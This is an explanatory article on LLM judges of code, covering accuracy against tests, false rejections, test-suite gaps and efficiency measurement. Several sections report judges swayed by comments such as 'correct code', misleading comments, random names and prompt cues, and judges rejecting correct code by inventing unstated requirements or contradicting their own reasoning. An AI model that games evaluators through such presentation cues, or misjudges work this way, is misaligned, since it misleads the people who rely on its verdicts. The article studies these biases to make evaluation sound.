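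Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use for this kind of task, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Assume that the judge forms an impression of each program, that the impressions of passing and failing programs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart. With the best possible cutoff, equal numbers of passing and failing programs, and independent impressions, the chances of a correct verdict are:

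single program: Φ(d / 2)

pair: Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rates of 72% and 50% in Java correspond to a *d* of about 0.58, which implies 61% accuracy on single functions and 66% on pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3, which implies at most 74% on single programs. Real judgments won't follow this statistical model exactly, but the difference it predicts is a reason not to read a pairwise score as the chance that a judge's approval of one program is right.

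Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges score each program from 1 to 5 on its own, then compared the scores within each pair. Qwen3-14B scored the working program higher in 45.5% of the pairs, the broken one higher in 7.6%, and both the same in 46.9%. When the scores differed, the working program had the higher one 86% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of 69%, close to the 72% Qwen3-14B reached when it chose between the two programs directly. Most of the trouble with this judge's pointwise scores therefore comes from ties. Other judges had worse problems; DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, scored the broken program higher more often than the working one.

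Pairwise judging helps when someone has several candidates and will use one of them anyway, but not when they have to decide whether to merge a single change.

### Longer prompts, trained judges and teams of agents

Several methods try to get a better verdict by having the judge work through more steps. In CodeJudge, by Tong and Zhang, the model first analyses what the code does, then uses that analysis and the problem description to decide whether the code is correct. Crupi and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, CodeJudge's accuracy was 57.0% on APPS, a set of competition-style problems, and 54.6% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use a wide range of libraries.

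*CODE-DITING*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, compared CodeJudge with simpler prompts on ten models. It collected 2,952 Python programs written by four small code models, labelled them with large test suites, and reported average accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Judge | Plain question | Chain of thought | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.9% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
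| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 63.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill 7B (reasoning) | 73.7% | 68.7% | 70.3% |

CodeJudge helped the model it was designed around and some larger ones, but it made Llama 3 8B a considerably worse judge. The reasoning models did best with the plain question. They already analyse the code before answering, and a prescribed procedure seems to interfere with that. Before using an elaborate judge prompt from an older paper, it makes sense to compare it with a one-line question.

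Accuracy varies widely between the benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On HumanEval, where 75% of the programs were correct, GPT-4o scored 73.1% with the plain question, less than it would have scored by accepting every program. Even DeepSeek-R1 only reached 74.8% on BigCodeBench, where rejecting every program would have scored 59.9%.

Yang and colleagues then trained two small judges, also called CODE-DITING, to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge many programs, discarded explanations whose verdicts contradicted the tests, and used another model to remove incoherent ones, which left 17,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.6% accuracy, slightly above GPT-4o with its best prompt, and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.7%. Specialised training can evidently work when the examples are about code and have been filtered using tests.

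CODE-DITING judges each program seven times and takes the majority verdict. If the seven verdicts were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 87% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the same model judges the same code each time. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely on programs that the judge usually gets wrong.

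Dividing the work among several agents can make a judge much less accurate. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested this on CodeJudgeBench pairs with MARCH, a published framework for verifying a model's claims. One agent assesses a program, another splits the assessment into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The program with more of its claims confirmed is chosen. Two Qwen3 models picked the working program 73.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 20.7% when used in this multi-agent setup.

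The team rarely preferred the broken program, but it declared a tie in 78 to 95% of comparisons, and a tie counts as an error. In about three quarters of the comparisons, its questions were the same for both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them. The checking agent also agreed with 81% of the claims it was given. Aly and colleagues argue that checking only works if the evidence is independent of the answer under review and differs between the candidates. Retrieved documents can provide evidence from outside the answer, but here the checking agent had only the problem and the code, which the first agent had already read.

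### Judges that reject correct code

Crupi and colleagues' most striking finding was that GPT-4-turbo accepted a lot of broken Java code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the opposite problem, with judges rejecting correct code. They paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks. Five judges assessed each program separately with three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected version of any code the judge rejected. The table gives the false rejection rates of three judges on two of the benchmarks.

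| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

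False acceptances were much rarer. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and none when it also had to explain its verdict. This gain was small compared with the increase in false rejections. On MBPP, the longest prompt raised the number of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 184 to 451. That trade-off might suit someone who can't tolerate a single bug, but a team that reads every rejection would soon stop doing so.

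The order of the steps probably explains why this seems to contradict the evidence that reasoning helps. Jin and Chen had the judge answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanation came too late to inform the verdict. Their longest prompt also gave the judge further work only if the answer was no, which may suggest that a defect is expected. A reasoning model, or a judge with a chain-of-thought prompt, analyses the code before giving a verdict. It therefore makes sense to ask for the analysis before the verdict, and to ask for a fix in a separate step, if at all.

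The choice of bugs explains much of the contrast with the GPT-4-turbo results. Most of the buggy programs in Jin and Chen's set are short functions with one known defect, while Crupi and colleagues used failing code that their models wrote. When Crupi and colleagues instead inserted bugs with a tool, their two strongest judges caught at least 88% of them. A low false acceptance rate on inserted bugs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch naturally occurring ones.

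Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the judge claimed a logic error, usually without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14% it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% on a boundary error that didn't exist, and in 12% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the false rejections may be due to the benchmarks, because a description can permit several behaviours while the "correct" solution implements only one of them.

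Even a correct rejection can come with a misleading explanation. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the judges' explanations with the known bugs. When a judge rightly rejected a program, its explanation matched the visible symptom, such as wrong output, more than 90% of the time, but matched the kind of bug only 38 to 75% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected the code and then gave reasons for accepting it, so an automated system that reads only the verdict would still block that code.

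Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, is the newest judge in these experiments, so the rates are for older models than developers use now. Stronger models will probably make fewer reading and logic errors. But no model can deduce a requirement that the description omits, and a judge that guesses it will sometimes guess something that doesn't match the tests.

### When the tests are wrong

All the error rates so far depend on the test results being correct, but some of CoderEval's original tests accepted functions that do nothing useful. Such tests were used for 26 of the 230 Java problems (11%) and one problem outside Java.

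This can happen when a test calls a function without checking the result, or when the expected result happens to be `null` or `0`. High test coverage doesn't rule it out, because coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they check the results.

If 100 programs pass their tests but eight of them are broken in ways the tests miss, a perfect judge will reject those eight and have a reported false rejection rate of 8%. These labeling errors matter more as judges improve, and differences of a few points between the best judges may come from gaps in the tests.

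Crupi and colleagues checked each test suite by running an empty function, a constant-returning function and the reference solution through it, which takes little effort and finds the worst suites. A suite that passes these checks can still miss subtler bugs. To estimate how many, one can automatically insert small bugs into the reference solution and count how many of the resulting mutants fail the tests. Another option is to use only problems with many tests, but this can eliminate most of the problems. CodeJudge-Eval started with 5,000 and kept 457.

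Larger test suites need checking too, because an added test can be wrong, for example if it uses an input that the specification doesn't permit. Yang and colleagues used an enlarged version of HumanEval that averages 764 tests per problem, up from fewer than ten. Three of them independently reviewed every program that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

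### Settling a disagreement

When a judge and a test disagree, there are more possibilities than a mistake by one or the other:

| Tests | Judge | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Rejects | The judge invented or misread something; the tests missed a bug; the specification doesn't cover the case; the judge objected to speed or style |
| Fail | Accepts | The judge missed a bug or lacked context; the test demands something the specification doesn't; the test environment is broken |

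When a program passes its tests but the judge rejects it, the quickest way to resolve the disagreement is to ask the judge for an input on which the program fails, the output the specification requires, and the sentence that requires it. Jin and Chen recommend much the same, because many false rejections are based on unsupported claims. Someone then runs the program on that input.

Suppose version C of the earlier Python example, which loses the order of the items, passes the tests but a judge rejects it. The judge should be able to give the input `[3, 1, 3, 1]` and the required answer `[3, 1]`, and running C on that input will show that the tests need a new case. If the judge rejects version B because it fails on a list of lists, running B will confirm the error but not whether B is incorrect, since the description doesn't say whether the items can be lists. Until someone decides that, neither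 accepting nor rejecting B should count for or against the judge.

When the judge accepts a program that fails a test, the test already supplies the input, so a person only has to check whether the expected output follows from the specification. If it doesn't, the test is wrong. Running the reference solution also helps, because if it fails too, the cause is probably the test or the environment.

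A suggested fix gives the evaluator something else to run. Jin and Chen tried this on programs that a judge had rejected and rewritten. They ran the original and the rewritten program on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o had derived from the specification:

- If both passed and behaved the same, the fix had changed nothing of importance, and they overturned the rejection.
- If the original passed and the fix failed, the judge had broken working code, and they overturned the rejection.
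- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, they showed the judge the failed tests and asked again, up to twice, and kept the rejection if that settled nothing.

Averaged over the five judges, false rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while false acceptances usually rose slightly. These gains overstate how well the procedure would work elsewhere, because the correct programs in the experiment were the benchmarks' own solutions and the procedure ran the benchmarks' own tests, which gave it something close to the correct answers. Without such tests, it would have to rely on the ones that GPT-4o wrote. The approach is still useful, because comparing two programs on the same inputs can reveal a difference in behaviour even when nobody has written down the expected outputs.

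When a large evaluation produces too many disagreements to review by hand, a random sample of each kind gives a reasonable estimate of how often the judge is right. The sample should also include some cases in which the judge and the tests agree. If reviewers correct labels only where the two disagree, the judge's measured accuracy can only go up, because bugs that both missed stay hidden.

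## Testing whether style and presentation change the correctness verdict

Comparing a judge's verdicts with test results shows how often the judge is right, but not what its verdicts depend on. A judge could match the tests fairly often by accepting any code that looks professional, since such code often works. But it would miss the bugs in tidy code, which developers most need help with.

One way to find out is to edit a program and ask the judge again. A behaviour-preserving edit, such as a new variable name, should leave the verdict unchanged. A mutant, with its inserted bug, should turn an acceptance into a rejection. Version B of the earlier Python example finds repeated items by keeping those whose count `n` satisfies `n > 1`. Some possible edits are:

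| Edit to version B | Effect on behaviour | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `n` to `count` | None | Same verdict |
| Add the comment `# correct code` | None | Same verdict |
| Change `n > 1` to `n >= 2` | None, because `n` is a whole number | Same verdict |
| Change `n > 1` to `n >= 1` | Returns every distinct item | Reject |

An automatic mutation tool could easily produce the third edit and label it a bug, so evaluators need to run the tests on every mutant and inspect any that pass.

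The experiment needs both style edits, such as renaming, and edits that introduce bugs. With style edits alone, a judge that accepts every program would look reliable because its verdict never changes, and with bugs alone, a judge that rejects every program would appear to catch them all. The experiment also needs a control in which the judge is given the unchanged program a second time, because the verdict sometimes changes even when the program is the same.

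### Names, comments and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested behaviour-preserving edits on a large scale. They took human-written solutions to beginner-level problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they used 200 problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, 2,000 programs in all. They removed the existing comments and then made one of six changes:

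- adding the comment "correct code"
- adding a comment that an expert wrote the code
- adding a comment that a beginner wrote it
- adding two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- replacing every variable name with 24 random letters
- adding a function that the program never calls

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Llama 3.1 models and two CodeLlama models. The prompt had them reason about the code before giving a verdict. The table converts the Python results for two of the judges into the share of programs each accepted. A good judge would accept most correct programs and few incorrect ones.

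| Change | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: incorrect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Misleading comments | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
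| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Adding the words "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, whether or not the programs worked. The effect was even larger on Llama 3.1 70B, which went from accepting 49% of correct Python programs to accepting 83%, and from rejecting 84% of incorrect ones to rejecting 58%. Claims of expert authorship had little effect, but a comment that attributed the code to a beginner made the judges stricter, and misleading comments made them much stricter still. Averaged over the six general-purpose judges and five languages, accuracy changed by about 16 percentage points with "correct code", 15.3 with misleading comments, 5.6 with the beginner comment, 4.3 with random names and 3.1 with an unused function. Programming language made almost no difference.

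Most of these edits moved the judge's cutoff but had much less effect on its ability to tell working programs from broken ones. GPT-4o's accuracy across correct and incorrect Python programs was 73.9% on the originals, 71.6% with "correct code" and 71.5% with misleading comments. In the signal detection model used earlier for pairs, the distance *d* between the two groups was about 1.4 both for the originals and with "correct code", and about 1.2 with misleading comments. Overall accuracy alone would therefore barely show the effects of these edits.

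The shift matters most when candidates differ in presentation. If every candidate carries the same comment, their ranking may not change. But if one model often describes its code as correct and another doesn't, the judge will accept the first model's code more often for the same quality of work. Reporting acceptance rates separately for passing and failing programs makes the shift visible.

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, partly because misleading comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7. But Llama had little room to become stricter, since it accepted 12% of correct Python programs without the comments and 2% with them. GPT-4o's accuracy had much more room to fall, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

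The judges' written reasoning suggests that different edits cause errors in different ways. One contest problem was to calculate how long a group of travellers needs to pass through five kinds of transport with limited capacity. The judge first explained correctly why the code worked. After the misleading comments were added, it repeated the comments' description of the code and used it to justify a rejection. In an example with "correct code" added to a broken program, the reasoning was sound but the final verdict contradicted it. With random variable names, the reasoning itself was wrong.

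Moon and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge of the Python programs to look more closely at names and unused code. Random one-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. They suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication, although people would probably find such names harder to read.

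Adding eight unused functions raised acceptance of correct programs from 80% to 89% and of incorrect ones from 37% to 53%. This also made the programs about six times as long, so the cause could be length alone. Or the judge may have given credit for the added code, because the unused functions came from working contest submissions. Adding eight unused functions of poor quality would help separate these explanations.

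### Trying to make the judge less impressionable

The only remedy Moon and colleagues tried was to have Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases and then reason through the program with them, without running the tests. The average change in accuracy caused by the edits fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. Misleading comments lost most of their effect, but the words "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before. The judge's accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

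It would be better to run the tests, since a comment can't change a program's output. When that isn't possible, an evaluator can strip the comments before judging, which removes four of the six changes. However, Jiang and colleagues found that judges of model-written code did better when the response kept its comments and reasoning. An evaluator can judge a sample with and without comments and see how many verdicts change.

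Moon and colleagues did not test changes to whitespace or indentation style, so their results can't show whether running an automatic formatter would change a judge's verdict.

### Harmless edits and inserted bugs on the same functions

Crupi and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on a smaller and more selective set. They took 332 functions (236 Java and 96 Python) that passed their tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each function, they made one mutant with an automatic tool and one behaviour-preserving version by hand, then had both models judge the two new versions.

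The harmless edits included renaming a variable to `var`, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, negating an `if` condition and swapping its branches, reordering independent statements, and inserting code with no effect. A quarter of the Java edits changed a loop, and nearly a third of the Python edits reordered statements.

| Judge | Accepted harmless edits, Java | Accepted harmless edits, Python |
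|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 79% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 46% |

Both judges rejected at least 88% of the mutants in each language, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. GPT-4-turbo rejected far more mutants than harmless edits, which is good evidence that it responded to the code's behaviour. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5-turbo, because it also rejected about half of the functions that still worked.

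GPT-4-turbo's rejection rates for harmless edits, 21% in Java and 36% in Python, probably overstate the effect of the edits. Crupi and colleagues selected functions that the judges had already accepted once, and some of those acceptances were due to chance. If GPT-4-turbo's verdict on each function had been a random draw at its overall acceptance rates for passing functions, it would have accepted only 72% of unchanged Java functions and 46% of unchanged Python ones the second time. It accepted more of the edited functions than that, 79% and 64%, but without a second verdict on the unedited functions, we can't tell how many rejections the edits caused. The pooled figures also don't separate the effect of editing loops from that of editing names.

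### Why another experiment found the opposite

A 2026 experiment on HumanEval-X, which extends the 164 HumanEval tasks to several programming languages, reached a less favourable conclusion. Judges, particularly larger ones, did well at scoring generated code but failed to separate correct solutions from minimally mutated ones. (*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) had chosen the same benchmark for testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

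The experiment compared the judges with a method that asks for no verdict at all. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or short piece of text, given what comes before it. Adding up the logarithms gives a score for the whole program:

log P(code | task) = Σ log P(token | task, earlier tokens)

This score was worse than the judges on generated code, but it consistently ranked the original solution above its mutant.

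Several differences could account for the contrast with Crupi and colleagues' results:

- **The question.** A judge that gives a quality score can award the same high mark to a program and its mutant. A judge that must accept or reject has to decide whether the defect matters.
- **The choice of functions.** Crupi and colleagues used only functions that both judges had accepted, which removes the cases where a judge would reject the original and the mutant alike.
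- **The mutants.** A random mutation can be anything from an obviously senseless expression to a boundary error that shows up on one input in a thousand, so two sets of mutants may differ greatly in difficulty.
- **Strictness.** A judge that rejects many working functions will also reject many mutants without having found the bug.

The log-probability result also needs a control. HumanEval's solutions have been public for years, and a model that has seen one in training will assign its exact wording a high probability. Any change to that wording, even a harmless one, would then lower the score. To show that log-probability tracks behaviour, an experimenter would have to compare mutants with behaviour-preserving edits of the same size.

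Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*. They made 348 mutants of four kinds from 134 accepted contest programs in C, C++ and Java. The subtlest kind changed a 64-bit integer to a smaller type, which fails only on large values, and the most blatant changed a plus to a minus. The other two shifted a boundary check or dropped a loop's last iteration. Another 207 versions had a harmless edit, either a comment or a change from `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two are equivalent. Each judge gave the probability that the contest system would accept the program.

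The main analysis used only cases in which the judge had given the original program a probability of at least 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its probability by more than 0.05 after one of 129 harmless edits, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so after 27 of 180. Yet DeepSeek was much better at telling accepted submissions from rejected ones. It would rank a random accepted submission above a random rejected one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% on that task, which was not reliably different from Claude, but it was clearly worse at separating mutants from harmless edits (0.75 for Gemini and 0.84 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance).

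High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge ignores harmless edits, and a stable judge may still be inaccurate. Claude's stability may come partly from its coarse answers. In one version of the main experiment, it used only 11 different probabilities while DeepSeek used 31, and a judge that uses few values can't show a slight reaction. A drop of 0.06 doesn't necessarily change the verdict, so the 27 reactions may not all be new rejections.

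Sometimes a judge identifies a change in behaviour but still accepts it as correct. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a program for merging overlapping or touching intervals. The program wrongly merged (1, 2) with (3, 4) because it tested whether the next interval started at or before the previous end plus one. The judge quoted this condition, accurately described its effect, and gave the program a perfect score for handling touching intervals. The visible tests included only a pair that shared an endpoint, which both the correct and the buggy conditions would merge. Reading the code more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the judge had misinterpreted the specification.

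### Rejecting correct code for being slow or ugly

The edits above test whether style influences the verdict indirectly. A judge can also cite efficiency or style as its reason for rejecting a program, even though the prompt asks only about correctness. Both Crupi et al. and Jin and Chen found such explanations uncommon in the false rejections they examined.

Counting the reasons a judge states will miss some influences on its verdict. For example, the judge that wrote sound reasoning and then accepted broken code labelled "correct code" never mentioned the label. Editing the code's presentation and checking whether the verdict changes can detect such unstated influences.

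Slowness can also be a legitimate reason to judge a program incorrect. Of the 517 contest submissions that Amin and colleagues collected, 147 failed because they exceeded the time limit. That limit is part of the specification, so a judge that ignores speed will accept programs that the contest rejects. For an ordinary function with no stated limit, slowness belongs under efficiency. The prompt should specify whether speed counts toward correctness and give the judge a separate place to report concerns about speed and style, so that it doesn't have to express them through the correctness verdict.

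### Do judges undervalue human-written code?

Crupi and colleagues report that judges overestimate code written by models and underestimate code written by people. They measured this with a bias coefficient:

bias = share the judge accepts − share that passes the tests

A positive coefficient means the judge is too generous overall. For Java code written by models, the coefficient averaged 0.24 to 0.33 across the five best judges and 0.32 to 0.42 across all eight, depending on which model wrote the code.

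For human-written code, it was −0.45 for the five best and −0.37 for all eight. The paper suggests that human code may seem less natural to a language model.

The sign of the human figure has a simpler explanation. The human-written functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, and Crupi and colleagues had kept only problems whose reference solution passed the tests. The second term in the formula was therefore 1 for every judge. This makes the coefficient for these functions the false rejection rate with a minus sign, so it could not be positive. Much of the model-written code failed its tests, so the judges had many chances to accept incorrect code.

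A fairer comparison looks only at functions that pass. Crupi and colleagues don't give that figure by author, but their other results allow an estimate for GPT-4-turbo in Java. It rejected 47% of the 184 human functions, or about 86. Let P be the number of the 1,221 model-written functions that passed. The judge accepted 50% of failing functions, rejected 28% of all passing ones, and had an average coefficient of about 0.28 on model-written code, so:

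0.50 × (1,221 − P) − [0.28 × (184 + P) − 86] ≈ 0.28 × 1,221

This gives a P of about 390. GPT-4-turbo would have rejected about 74 of those functions, or 19%, compared with 47% of the human-written ones. The 19% is approximate because the published figures are rounded, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

The difference is probably real, but authorship may not be the cause. The human functions cover all 184 problems, including those that no model solved. The passing model-written functions come disproportionately from easier problems, where correct answers may also be easier to recognise.

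To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter would take problems for which both a human and a model wrote a passing solution, hide who wrote each one, and compare the judge's false rejection rates for human and model code within each problem. The same comparison on failing solutions would show whether the judge is also more lenient towards models' bugs. Style could still explain any remaining gap, because human and model code differ in length, comments and use of outside libraries. To test this, the experimenter could have a model restyle the human functions, run the tests to confirm that they still work, and repeat the comparison.

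Crupi and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own code. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 on its own Java functions and 0.19 to 0.35 on other models' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. The four other judges that performed reasonably well showed no self-preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, scored 0.13 on its own code and 0.14 on CodeLlama 7B's. These comparisons have a milder version of the same flaw, since the coefficient depends on how much of each model's code fails. Separate error rates would be more informative.

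### Cues in the prompt

Presentation includes the prompt text around the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues left both candidates in each pair unchanged and altered one cue in the prompt at a time. They tested twelve kinds of cue, including candidate order, visible model names, appeals to authority, claims about what most people prefer, distractions, and a suggestion that one candidate is a refined version. The tasks were code generation, code repair and test generation, and the judges included two open models based on Qwen and a closed GPT model.

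Several cues made the judges more likely to choose whichever candidate the prompt favoured. Accuracy rose when that candidate was correct and fell, often sharply, when it wasn't. The largest change for the GPT judge was in test generation, where a distraction cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Some shifts were large enough to change the ranking of models.

The wording of the prompt is easier to control than the presentation of the code, because the evaluator writes it. The prompt should leave out model names and labels such as "improved version". Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the candidates and reporting how far accuracy changes under altered prompts. Evaluators should report results separately for cues that favour the right candidate and cues that favour the wrong one, because averaging them can hide the problem when the gains and losses partly cancel.

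### Coding style in larger patches

Most of these experiments use short programs, with edits that no developer would make. In *The effort halo*, Faros AI, which sells tools for evaluating engineering work, tests its own judge on patches to real software projects. One model lists the requirements for each task, and another scores the patch against that list from 0 to 1, without running the code or being told which model wrote it.

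The company collected patches from seven models on 217 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses tests to check changes to existing software, and kept only the patches that passed none of the relevant tests. The model whose failed patches scored highest averaged 0.86, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks. The failed patches from a model that had solved 33% had a lower average score.

Models that got unexpectedly high scores also tended to write more comments, logging and error handling. Faros AI tested whether these features were the cause by adding them to failed patches:

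| Change to a failed patch | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Added neutral comments | −0.009 |
| Added comments praising the patch | +0.003 |
| Removed the original comments | −0.006 |
| Added logging, error handling and comments (Python) | −0.05 |
| The same in TypeScript and JavaScript | −0.07 |
| The same in Go | −0.03 |

Faros AI couldn't distinguish the effects of comments alone from zero, and the extra code lowered the score, mainly because it made the patch stray beyond the task. By elimination, Faros AI attributes the differences between models to the overall structure of their code, such as how they divide up the logic, but it acknowledges that this is an inference.

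Its best evidence comes from keeping the model the same and changing the harness, the software that lets a model read files and make edits. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with a harness called Agentless and 0.47 with one called SWE-agent. For GPT-4o, the averages were 0.61 and 0.40. But besides affecting style, a harness determines which files the model finds and whether it can check its work, so some failed patches may have been closer to a solution than others, even if none passed any tests. Rewriting the same failed patch in the style of another harness while preserving its behaviour would be a stronger test.

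Faros AI's result for praising comments seems to conflict with the effect of "correct code" on Moon and colleagues' judges, but the tests differ. Faros AI's judge checks a list of specific requirements, which leaves less room for a general impression, and the patches it judges belong to larger projects. Moon and colleagues' judges date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be less influenced by praise. Nobody has yet varied the rubric and the judge separately on the same programs, so it is too early to assume that comments no longer matter.

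In its own comparisons, Faros AI now treats average scores as tied if they differ by less than 0.07, which corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. It estimates each model's style advantage from a small set of tasks with working tests and uses those estimates to adjust close results. When the judge only had to choose the best of several patches for the same task, the company found no style effect beyond chance.

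## Judging efficiency against measured run time and memory

"Efficiency" in a rubric can mean how a program's resource use grows with the size of its input, how long it takes to run, or how much memory it uses at its peak. Which of two programs ranks as more efficient can depend on the measure used.

In the earlier Python example, doubling the number of distinct items roughly quadruples the work of version A, which searches a list, but only doubles the work of version B, which uses a `Counter`. These growth rates are written as O(n²) for A and O(n) for B, a notation that leaves out how long each step takes.

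On short lists, the time per step decides which version is faster. Suppose a comparison takes 20 nanoseconds, a `Counter` update takes 50, and setting up the `Counter` takes 1,000. These figures are invented. For n distinct items, A makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and B makes n updates, so:

time for A = 20 × n(n − 1)/2 nanoseconds

time for B = 1,000 + 50n nanoseconds

A is faster than B on lists of up to 13 items. On five items, A takes 200 nanoseconds and B takes 1,250, but on 10,000 items, A takes one second and B takes half a millisecond.

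A uses less memory. In standard Python, a `Counter` with 10,000 distinct items takes up about three times as much memory as a list of the same items, because it also stores the counts and keeps spare slots for fast lookup. A rubric with a single efficiency score leaves the judge to decide how much the extra memory matters.

### What a judge can tell from the code

A judge can often work out how a program's run time grows with its input by reading the code. It has to notice nested loops, know which operations scan a whole list, and recognise library calls that hide a loop. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs*, compare two models' code for checking whether a number is prime. GPT-3.5's version tries divisors up to the square root of the number, while Code Llama's tries every smaller number. Reading the code is enough to work out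 that, for a prime near one million, the first does about 1,000 divisions and the second about one million.

Some evidence suggests that judges recognise such differences. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two people compared 308 pairs of solutions, each with a standard version and a supposedly faster one, and classified how the code had changed and whether the change could affect speed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the same pairs and agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.75 and 0.72 respectively.

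But all 308 pairs came from tasks on which 30 timed runs had shown no reliable difference in speed. For 209 of them, the people concluded that the change should plausibly help, but not on the inputs provided. In one pair, which closely resembles the running example, the change replaces repeated calls to `list.count` with a `Counter`, but the test lists were too short for this to matter. A judge can therefore be right about the algorithm even when its verdict disagrees with the measured run times.

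Run time also depends on things that aren't in the code, such as the hardware, the operating system's scheduling and the library versions (*EffiPair*, 2026). It depends on the input too, for example how many distinct values a list contains.

When a judge can't run a program, asking how the program's run time and memory use grow with the size of a stated kind of input, and which line accounts for most of that use, is better than asking how efficient the program is. Someone can check the answer by running the program on inputs of increasing size.

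### Measuring run time and memory

The comparison should include only correct programs and use inputs large enough to show differences between the algorithms. Many benchmarks use inputs that are too small. Le and colleagues re-examined 1,538 tasks from four Python efficiency benchmarks, which supply a standard solution and a faster one for each task. They ran both solutions 30 times on a desktop computer with no other programs running, then tested whether the times differed by more than chance would explain.

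Only 94 of the "faster" solutions (6.1%) were significantly faster. The true share may be slightly higher, because Le and colleagues counted any that failed tests or timed out as not faster. They sampled 308 of the others and found that 15 were identical to the standard solution and 84 had only changes such as renamed variables. For the remaining 209, the test inputs were too easy to show a difference in speed. One task's faster solution reduced the work from O(n³) to O(n²), but the longest list in its tests had six numbers.

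Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests. The new tests showed a significant difference in about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown none. To build *TRACE*, a benchmark of how efficiently translated code runs, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write small programs that generate large inputs, because a list of a million items won't fit in a model's response. They kept an input only if known-good solutions in C++, Java and Python all ran on it and gave the same output.

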